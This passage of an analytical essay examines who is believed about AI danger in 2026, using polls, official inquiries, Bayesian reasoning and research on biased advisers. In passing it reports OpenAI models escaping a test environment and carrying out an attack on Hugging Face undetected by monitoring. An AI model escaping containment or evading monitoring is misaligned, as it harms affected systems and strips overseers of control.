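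Altman did not fare worse than other AI leaders after July in a survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, which suggests that people were not punishing individual companies for their errors. According to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*, around 70% did not trust him to act responsibly on AI, about the same as for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Distrust was higher for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, at about 76%, and highest for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, at 81%.

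Anthropic's withdrawn pledge is a possible but unlikely explanation for Amodei's figure. Many young people probably don't know who he is, and respondents who have to say yes or no about a stranger who runs an AI company will often say no. These figures measure opinions of the industry as much as of the individuals.

### How much trust was left to lose

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, which predates the July attack, found that Americans had net positive trust only in themselves, their families and their friends. Every other entity it tested, including AI companies and news organisations, scored below zero. According to IPS Journal, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had already risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. The four companies' failures came later, so they cannot explain that rise.

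Some of the distrust isn't about AI. Rachyl Jones's *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell three points worldwide going into 2026, in a survey by the public relations firm Edelman. Trust in schools, health care and banks fell too.

The effect of a broken assurance can be hard to see when few people trusted the company to begin with. Suppose that one in ten of the people who still trust a company stop after a failure. If 18% of people trust it, as in the 2023 survey, the figure falls by 1.8 points, which a normal poll can't detect. If 60% trust it, the figure falls by 6 points and makes the news. A newspaper that reported the two polls would tell readers that the public reacted much more strongly to the second failure, although the same share of people who had trusted the company changed their minds each time.

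People who still trust a distrusted company may also be harder to persuade than the average person. They have trusted it through years of bad publicity, probably for a strong reason such as liking the product. In that case the company would lose less than one in ten of them, and the small fall in trust would be partly real.

Low trust beforehand is therefore a good explanation for a small fall in trust, but the surveys don't yet show that the fall was small. Showing that would have required asking the same people the same question about the same company before and after July. The best group to survey would be people who started with more trust.

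A failed reassurance could lose a developer far more goodwill among daily AI users than among the public as a whole. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of British people had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers. But among people who used AI every day, 41% were favourable and 34% unfavourable, while 76% of people who never used it were unfavourable. YouGov concludes that people like the companies more as they use AI more, though it could equally be that people who dislike the companies avoid their products.

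### Officials

Officials can act on their distrust by demanding documents and testimony. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican and long-standing critic of technology companies, opened an inquiry into the same attack.

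The investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is a more doubtful example. At the end of September an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to one press account, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack can't have caused it, though it may well have given the investigators more to ask about.

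The inquiries mean that OpenAI can no longer choose what to disclose to these officials. This could be the most damaging consequence of its errors if the documents show that managers had ignored the warnings. The inquiries don't prove that officials have stopped believing the company, because prosecutors also subpoena companies they trust, and a senator may open an inquiry because the subject is popular.

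Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington a week after the disclosure to press for the fast release of his company's latest model. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI. By late September the federal government had done little in response. President Trump favoured rapid development, and the House was in recess until November.

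The delay in telling the government about the Medicare access may do more damage in Australia than the access itself. A government can accept that a new technology will sometimes fail, but it needs to hear about failures in time to protect people. Officials who waited weeks for such news have reason to want a legal duty to report, because they can no longer assume the company will tell them.

### Customers and investors

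Reported sales figures show no sign that customers have deserted OpenAI. A press report in mid-August put its annual recurring revenue at over $40 billion, and another at the end of September put it near $70 billion. Annual recurring revenue is usually the latest month's income from continuing customers multiplied by twelve. The second figure came from unnamed sources, and OpenAI didn't comment on it. A 75% rise in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may not count the same things.

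Anthropic's reported figure passed $65 billion by the end of July, five months after the company changed its pause pledge. That figure also comes from an unnamed source. Both companies probably grew quickly after their errors, but how much they grew is uncertain.

A company's growth doesn't show that an error did it no harm, because it might otherwise have grown faster. Customers also buy for reasons that have little to do with safety assurances. A business that has built its software around one company's models can't switch quickly, and it may not know of a rival with a better record. User numbers are even weaker evidence, since many people use chatbots for free and have no subscription to cancel.

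People can also use a product they don't trust. YouGov concluded from a December 2025 poll of 1,287 Americans that AI use might be increasing without a matching increase in trust. OpenAI's customers may resemble the experiment participants who went back to relying on a faulty AI system without regaining their trust in it.

Investors also seem undeterred. Late in September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, though investors hadn't yet paid that price. The Hugging Face attack may even have impressed them, because it showed how capable OpenAI's models were, despite embarrassing the company over its controls.

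Computer security specialists were more critical. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of a security company, told The Stack that OpenAI should have completely isolated its test environment, and that proper monitoring would have revealed the escape immediately. OpenAI acknowledged The Stack's questions about this but didn't answer them. Specialists are a small audience, but large companies often consult them before giving an AI system access to confidential files.

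### Losing trust and keeping power

These cases support the claim that a developer can lose trust and keep its power, at least for a few months. In 2026 OpenAI had little public trust, had two escapes and faced several inquiries. It still began releasing Astra about six weeks after disclosing the first attack, and its income seems to have kept growing.

Part of that power is control over information. People who no longer trust OpenAI still have to rely on its system cards to learn what its models can do, and on its technical report to learn what went wrong. When Fortune asked whether the models behind the attack had reached the Critical level, nobody outside the company could settle the question. Advocates lack this protection because readers who lose trust in their reports can stop reading them.

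The power does have limits. IPS Journal argues that public distrust led to tighter regulation of banks after the 2008 financial crisis and to the closure of Germany's nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The German example is weaker, since an earlier government had already planned to give up nuclear power. The article also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more cash than they take in. They need new customers, further investment and permission to build data centres. A local council can block construction by refusing a permit, which a disappointed customer can't do. In the survey of young Americans, 60% wanted data centre construction to slow down and 15% wanted it to speed up.

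British ministers did not lose responsibility for food safety until four years after events contradicted their reassurances about beef. A few months of strong sales after July 2026 are too short a period to show how much OpenAI's errors will eventually harm it.

The other half of the claim, that an advocate has little besides credibility, is only partly true. Advocates have no models to sell and no secrets to withhold, so if officials stop believing them, they may have no other way to influence policy. But events can also provide evidence for an advocate's argument. After the Hugging Face attack, *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* quoted Nate Soares, who called it a "warning shot" and asked for international cooperation to stop making AI models smarter. OpenAI had announced the attack, so he didn't need to persuade anyone that it had happened.

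Credibility and power therefore need separate measurements. Suppose a developer loses half the people who believed it after a false reassurance, while an advocate loses a tenth of theirs after an overclaim. The developer has lost far more credibility, but if it keeps its customers and the advocate loses the only legislator willing to sponsor a bill, the advocate has lost more power. We can't use sales figures to compare their credibility or opinion polls to compare their power.

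## How a speaker's interests decide whether the next alarm is believed

When the next alarm about AI comes, listeners will ask what the speaker stands to gain by it. They also need to know how often the speaker warns when there is no danger, because an alarm is weak evidence if the speaker would have raised it whether or not the danger was real, even if the speaker is honest and has little to gain.

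### How far a warning should change your mind

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds than with percentages. A 10% chance that a model is dangerous means odds of 1 to 9. When someone makes a statement about the model, you multiply those odds by the statement's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the person is to make the statement if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of new AI models are dangerous. An advocate warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so the advocate's warning raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which is a 14% chance. A developer loses sales by warning about its own products, so it warns about only 40% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 8, so its warning raises the chance of danger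 to 47%.

Now suppose the developer finds that warnings impress investors and starts warning about 30% of its harmless models. The ratio drops to 1.3, and a warning raises the estimated chance of danger to only 13%, slightly less than a warning from the advocate would. The table also covers reassurances, assuming that speakers call a model safe whenever they don't warn about it.

| Speaker | Warns about dangerous models | Warns about harmless models | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
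|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Developer that loses sales by warning | 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |
| Developer that warns for publicity | 40% | 30% | 13% | 9% |

The advocate's reassurance is stronger evidence than the developer's because the advocate would call only 10% of the dangerous models safe, while the developer would call about 60% of them safe. Each speaker is most informative when they say something they don't usually say.

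The developer's warnings are convincing but rare. Out of 1,000 models, including 100 dangerous ones, the developer would issue 85 warnings, 40 of them correct. The advocate would issue 630, 90 of them correct. Someone who listened only to the developer would miss 60 dangerous models.

Listeners seldom know whether a developer warns for publicity, and even a mild suspicion makes its warnings much less convincing. If they think there is a 20% chance that it does, its warning raises their estimate that the model is dangerous from 10% to 31%, instead of 47%. If the model then proves harmless, their suspicion rises from 20% to 60%, and the developer's next warning will raise their estimate only to 18%. The advocate's next warning would still raise it to 14% after a false alarm, because they already knew that the advocate warns about most harmless models. A single false alarm can therefore reduce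 the credibility of a developer that people thought candid much more than that of a known alarmist.

### Why a biased adviser can be useful

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may sometimes do better to consult advisers who lean towards the option the decision maker already favours than to consult neutral ones. Myers (1998) explains why in *When biased advice is a good thing*, a study of foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a bad plan in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. For example, if a general who favours most wars advises against one, the president should probably worry that the plan is bad.

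Montanari and Nunnari (2019) model two sources with opposite biases. Each tells the truth when it knows it and otherwise reports whatever it favours. They find that a listener should consult the source that shares their leaning, unless the other source is sufficiently more reliable. In an online experiment with equally reliable sources, participants were also more likely to seek the source that agreed with them.

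Suppose an official thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. An advocate and a developer each know the truth half the time. When they don't know, the advocate says "dangerous" and the developer says "safe". The advocate's warning raises the official's estimate to only 18%, but the developer's warning must be true, because the developer never warns without knowing. If the official would delay the model only when danger was more likely than not, only the developer's advice could change the decision.

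The answer reverses if a delay does little harm. Suppose the official thinks a 5% chance of danger justifies a delay. The official will delay the model by default, and a developer's reassurance won't change that, because it lowers the official's estimate only to just above 5%. The advocate's reassurance, which in this example is always true, would persuade the official to let the model go ahead. A developer's warnings are therefore most useful to people who would otherwise go ahead, and an advocate's reassurances to people who would otherwise stop.

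People may also have worse reasons for consulting their own side. An official who reads only industry briefings because they are comfortable to read may miss the one that contains a warning.

### When a good record is worth spending

Listeners can't see a speaker's motives, so they often judge by past behaviour. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how a speaker becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and when the speaker gains by exploiting that reputation. A speaker with bad motives may therefore be honest for years, until a lie becomes valuable enough.

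For example, suppose that being believed is worth $40 million a year to a developer, and that one false reassurance would save a product worth $300 million but destroy the developer's credibility. A developer that expects to be in business for another ten years would lose $400 million by lying, so it tells the truth. One that expects only five more years would lose $200 million, so it lies. If both had the same honest record until then, listeners couldn't have told them apart.

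A speaker's good record on small matters is weak evidence that they will be reliable on a very large one. This applies to a company about to sell its shares to the public and to an advocate who thinks one vote in a legislature will settle humanity's future. The advocate may care more about winning that vote than about being believed afterwards.

### Honest speakers who hold back

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) asks what an honest adviser would do if listeners suspected her of bias. He imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to tackle racism. If she tells a policy maker so, he may decide that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. She might therefore recommend a policy she thinks is bad, only so that he will listen to her later.

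The same thing could happen to an academic who studies AI. Suppose listeners think the academic is 75% likely to be an impartial expert, who judges correctly 80% of the time, and 25% likely to be a zealot, who always warns. As in Morris's model, danger and safety start out equally likely. If the academic reports honestly, these are the results.

| Academic's statement | Outcome | Listeners' confidence that the academic is impartial | Chance of danger after the academic's next warning |
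|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Danger was real | 71% | 66% |
| Warning | No danger | 38% | 57% |
| Reassurance | Either | 100% | 80% |

Even a correct warning slightly lowers the academic's credibility, because zealots are certain to give it and impartial experts are only 80% likely to. A reassurance, even a wrong one, proves the academic is not a zealot, because a zealot would never give one. An academic who sees a moderate danger now and expects a worse one later therefore has a reason to keep quiet.

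Morris shows that if honest advisers care enough about their reputations, listeners learn nothing from any adviser. Honest advisers avoid saying what a biased adviser would say, which makes saying it more damaging to a speaker's reputation, so biased advisers stop saying it too. But he also finds that concern for reputation restrains biased advisers and helps listeners identify them. Any of these effects could be the largest.

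His model also suggests a new reason why trust rose after managers gave an unnecessary warning in the nuclear plant experiment. People probably suspect plant managers of leaning towards "safe", so any warning from them, true or false, counts against that suspicion. People suspect advocates of leaning towards "dangerous", so a false alarm confirms it. On this account, people would forgive AI developers for a false alarm, as participants forgave the managers, but would not forgive advocates.

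Nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers keep quiet to protect their reputations. The model predicts that researchers on both sides would. One who thinks an AI system is safe may fear looking like an industry mouthpiece, and one who thinks it is dangerous may fear that people will call the warning an advertisement. Contracts can silence people too. According to Astral Codex Ten, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

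### Speaking against your own side

These models describe ideal reasoners. In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested whether ordinary listeners also take a speaker's interests into account. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could make major changes, at some financial risk, or gradual ones, which might leave the river permanently ruined. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

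Some participants learned that the lawyer had worked with industrial interests, and others that he had worked with environmental ones. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either a group of company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who relied on tourism. He was more persuasive when his background or his audience had led people to expect him to argue the other side.

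People doubted the lawyer for different reasons. When he had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but saw the facts in a biased way (knowledge bias). When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere (reporting bias). An honest AI advocate could therefore seem sincere and still persuade few people, while a developer suspected of warning for publicity could seem insincere and also fail to persuade.

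Wood then tested the idea on 288 students, who read about a student known for supporting or opposing free speech. When his view on pornography went against his general outlook, readers thought he was less biased and attributed his view more to the facts, but they did not rate him as more sincere. Her thesis is inconsistent about whether he also changed more minds, so it is weak support for the claim that surprising speakers are more persuasive.

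Readers also remembered fewer of his arguments when his position was surprising. Wood suggests that when people don't care much about a subject, they take a speaker's apparent lack of bias as a reason to skip the details. Similarly, a reader impressed that an AI company has warned about its own product may not check what the company found.

### Good motives and good judgement

People also trust speakers who share their values. To separate this from trust in a speaker's accuracy, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (*Trust in motives, trust in competence*, 2008) asked 152 students to estimate the annual risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and mining. Each student received advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. The better adviser's figures were typically off by about 5%, and the worse one's by about 20%. A short profile showed whether each adviser agreed with the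 student on five statements, such as "money matters more than most things".

After 16 estimates with feedback, the students made another 16 without it. They relied more on the adviser who had been accurate and on the adviser who shared their values, but neither effect changed the size of the other. So sharing an adviser's values didn't lead the students to excuse poor advice, although the theory behind the study had allowed for this. An advocate whom the public sees as well meaning shouldn't count on that to reduce the loss of credibility after an overclaim.

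The students could see the correct answer after each early estimate, though, which people rarely can with AI. Earlier surveys by the researchers who proposed the theory suggested that people who know little about a hazard rely on their trust in a speaker's motives instead of judging the speaker's competence, although a later study didn't fully confirm this. If it is true, arguments over AI will be mostly about motives until more of the predictions can be checked.

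The students also distinguished good advisers from bad ones more clearly in how they used the advice than in how much trust they reported. On a scale where 0.5 meant equal trust in both, their use of the advice scored about 0.6 in favour of the better adviser, and their stated trust about 0.56. A poll on whom people trust about AI may therefore understate how much attention they pay to a good record.

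### Is the alarm an advertisement?

Three events in 2026 made speakers' motives the main subject of the argument over AI warnings. In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and said that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down.

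Critics use the word "criti-hype" for warnings that advertise a technology's power. Jones applies it to Coxon and to Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction at 10%. Jones writes that when a new catastrophe arrives, he can't tell whether it is real or whether "an IPO lurks around the corner" (an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public).

Parmy Olson's Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* makes a similar case about Mythos. She notes that Anthropic publicised its caution with a slick video while preparing for an IPO, and that OpenAI had also attracted interest by holding back GPT-2. She cites research going back to the 1940s showing that speakers can be more persuasive if they admit weaknesses in their case. But she finds Anthropic's evidence "unsettling" and concedes that outsiders who can't examine the model would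 struggle to say how much is scaremongering.

A company's interests matter less when others can check its claims, as they could with the software flaws that Mythos found. Suspicion of its motives should count more when the company generalizes from those flaws to what the model could do in the wrong hands, because listeners have to take much more on trust.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, called the push for a slowdown "self-serving". According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argues that it makes OpenAI and Anthropic look extraordinarily powerful to investors and protects them from Chinese and open-source competitors, who are catching up.

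Whether a slowdown would protect the leading AI companies depends on how governments or companies designed it. Expensive licences would hurt small rivals most. A limit on how capable any model could be would help those rivals, because they could catch up while the leaders stayed at the limit. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that antitrust law shouldn't let large AI companies coordinate in ways that keep out cheaper competitors. His argument is a good reason to examine the details of any agreement, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

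Sam Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". A company exaggerating the danger to sell shares would presumably go ahead and sell them. Burry saw the delay as confirmation too, arguing that it buys time and strengthens the impression that the technology is very powerful. He may be right, but if the marketing theory predicts both a sale and a delay, neither is evidence for it.

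In 2025 his fund disclosed options that would pay out if shares in Nvidia and Palantir fell, so he too stood to gain if other investors came to think that AI companies were overselling their products. He may not hold such positions now, and his argument could be sound even if he does.

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes a more careful version of the charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks may be real and the speakers sincere, but argues that their warnings sell the technology anyway, "intentional or not", because customers will assume that an AI capable of ending civilisation can answer their emails.

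A warning isn't less credible just because it brings a company publicity. If a smoke alarm company sells more alarms after every fire, we don't conclude that the fires are fake. Publicity makes a warning weaker evidence of danger only if it leads companies to warn more often when there is no danger.

Financial interests could inflate alarm about AI without anyone lying. Suppose two equally honest founders disagree about how powerful AI will become. Investors give more money to the one who expects it to transform the world, so that founder's company grows and the public hears mostly from people with that view. As a group, the speakers the public hears would then be more alarmed than the evidence justified. Neither Serazio nor the companies' defenders have shown how strong this effect is.

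### The replies

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, thinks the warnings aren't marketing because they hurt the companies. Politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, which could delay data centres and damage both companies' IPOs. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he writes. Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’* also reports that growing alarm about AI pushed stocks down that month.

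A warning can be meant as advertising even if it fails as advertising, so the outcome doesn't prove what the speakers intended. Kantrowitz's argument is stronger if the companies could have foreseen the political reaction, and by September they probably could, because polls had shown for years that Americans were worried about AI. A company that wanted only to look powerful could have published test scores instead of issuing warnings.

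Scott Alexander, writing in October on Astral Codex Ten, rejects the marketing theory for three reasons. The warnings also come from people without a company to promote, company leaders held these views before they had companies, and a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". To show that independent experts are worried too, he cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

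The survey is better evidence than a list of famous names, because it includes people who would never have spoken up in public. Respondents also have less reason to worry about looking like zealots, so Morris's problem is smaller. But worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and academics gain grants and attention when people think their field is important. Knowing how AI systems work also doesn't necessarily make them good at forecasting the fate of humanity.

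Alexander's evidence about Amodei is good. In 2013, when Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, he took part in a long recorded discussion about the dangers of superhuman AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they would cooperate. His call for a slowdown in 2026 closely resembles that hope. He is unlikely to have invented the fear to sell shares in a company he founded years later.

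That answers the charge of reporting bias, since long-held fears are evidence of honesty, but it makes knowledge bias more plausible. If Amodei has been warning since 2013, he might well have warned in 2026 whatever Anthropic's latest models were like. Alexander has shown that Amodei isn't like the developer in the earlier example, who warns for publicity, but he may be more like the advocate, whose sincere warning moves a listener only from 10% to 14%.

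The timing of Amodei's call might add to its credibility. He pointed to recent security incidents and to how far AI was helping to build its successors, and as the head of a developer he could see evidence about both that outsiders couldn't. But he also spoke within days of Coxon's resignation, when staff, journalists and politicians were pressing Anthropic to respond. People could reasonably doubt him for the same reason that listeners in the river experiment doubted the lawyer who told his audience what it wanted to hear.

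Amodei's proposal was also only partly against his interest. If every developer slowed down together, Anthropic would lose revenue but keep its position relative to its rivals. Slowing down alone would have been more convincing, but in February Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to do so regardless of what its rivals did. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown, but their interests are just as easy to identify. Huang, for example, sells the chips that faster development requires.

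### The president's hoax charge

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call, President Trump called the danger a hoax in a series of posts. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, writes that the posts recast the safety debate in personal terms. Trump accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and compared the warnings with the investigation into his campaign's links to Russia and with global warming, which he also calls a hoax.

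NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* reports that Trump asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would bankrupt the companies, they are speaking against their own interests by asking for it, and listeners should take them more seriously. Burry avoids this problem by arguing that a slowdown would help the companies. He and Trump both dismiss the warnings, but they disagree about whether acting on them would hurt the companies.

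The likelihood ratio applies to denials of danger as well as to alarms. Trump has made AI data centres central to his economic plans, sees AI as a race with China, and has called several other things hoaxes. Suppose he would call an AI danger a hoax 95% of the time if it were imaginary and 90% of the time if it were real. His denial should lower a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to about 9.5%. If he had announced that he was frightened, the estimate should have changed much more.

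He made one small concession that day, telling a technology conference by phone that "we have to be a little bit careful" while repeating that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. The same article quotes the investor Brad Gerstner, who complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" with a political agenda behind them. Gerstner runs an investment firm that backs technology companies, so listeners would expect him to object whether or not the tactics were hyperbolic.

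The hoax charge may still influence who is believed, because people trust speakers who share their values. It may also affect who speaks. Trump called opponents of AI "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", which gives officials and government contractors a reason to keep quiet about their doubts. Those who warn anyway will be more credible, but there will probably be fewer of them. Amodei could withstand the insult, and two weeks later he stood near Trump at a press briefing after a meeting between the president and AI executives.

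### Who might raise the next alarm

The people who could raise the next alarm differ in what they know as well as in what they want.

| Speaker | What they can see | What they gain from an alarm | What they lose by a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Unreleased models, internal tests and incident logs | Attention from investors, and perhaps rules that burden rivals | Sales, political goodwill and belief in its next warning |
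| Departing employee | Their own work up to the day they left | Publicity, book deals and jobs in advocacy | Standing with future employers, often after giving up shares |
| Advocate | Published reports, released models and leaks | Donations, members and influence over laws | Access to officials, and much of their influence |
| Academic | Released models and published research | Grants and attention for their field | Standing among colleagues |
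| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | A bigger role and budget | Access to developers, and a reputation for neutrality |

Departing employees look like the most credible speakers because leaving can cost them a lot of money. Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Big Technology notes that speaking out can also lead to podcasts, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, but says this probably doesn't invalidate the warnings. For most people, losing millions would outweigh those rewards, so Coxon's sincerity is hard to question.

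Whether he is right is a separate question. Prospect says the debate began with a junior researcher's resignation. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says the press treats industry insiders as experts, whether enthusiastic or frightened, and ignores outside critics. An employee may know a great deal about one model but no more than anyone else about how governments would respond to a disaster.

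Some employees of a large AI company will resign in alarm even if its models are harmless. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, each with a 0.1% chance per year of resigning in alarm if its models are harmless and a 0.3% chance if they are dangerous. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 86% if the models are harmless and almost 100% if they are dangerous, so a single resignation is weak evidence of danger. Six in a year would be about 13 times as likely if the models were dangerous. Journalists could learn more by counting resignations than by interviewing the latest person to leave, although a few people who leave together after talking to one another should count as one resignation.

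The same caution applies to warnings from several people at one company. Suppose that Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei each gave a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they had reached their views independently, the three warnings together would raise a 10% estimate to 47%. If they had all learned their views from the same colleagues and internal tests, the warnings might raise it only to 18%.

Advocates see the least, but because audiences expect them to warn, they could be very persuasive about which dangers aren't serious. They seldom use this credibility. Jones comes close to doing so. He campaigns against AI companies, yet he says that Coxon and Hubinger offered no evidence for their predictions of extinction. That criticism carries more weight from him than it would from an investor. But he isn't speaking entirely against his interests, because he wants the public to worry about copyright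 theft, bias and environmental damage instead. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, quoted in Prospect, is similarly concerned that a "future fantasy" distracts from governing today's technology.

Academics' interests are harder to judge because some academics work, or used to work, for companies. Alexander counts Geoffrey Hinton as independent, though Hinton gave his warnings after leaving Google. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for the same research, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Neither LeCun's interest nor Amodei's proves him wrong, but a listener should be equally ready to discount what both men say.

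Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute seem both informed and disinterested, since they can test models and have none to sell. Their main weakness is that they need the developer's permission. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research analyse only one week of the events around the Hugging Face attack, and an evaluator that embarrassed a company might get even less access next time. The British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, which could lead its institute to soften its criticism.

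Another invented example shows what that dependence would do. An independent evaluator flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. Its warning raises a 10% chance of danger to 57%, and its reassurance lowers the chance to about 4%. An evaluator that fears losing access warns only when it is very sure, so it flags 30% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones. Its warning raises the chance slightly more, to 63%, but it flags half as many dangerous models, and its reassurance lowers the chance only to 7%, no better than the developer's own.

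A developer could therefore gain credibility by giving up control over what evaluators see and publish. Amodei's proposal included giving independent evaluators deeper access to developers. If the evaluators could publish without the company's approval and kept their access after a critical report, people could believe a reassurance about Anthropic's models without judging Anthropic's motives.
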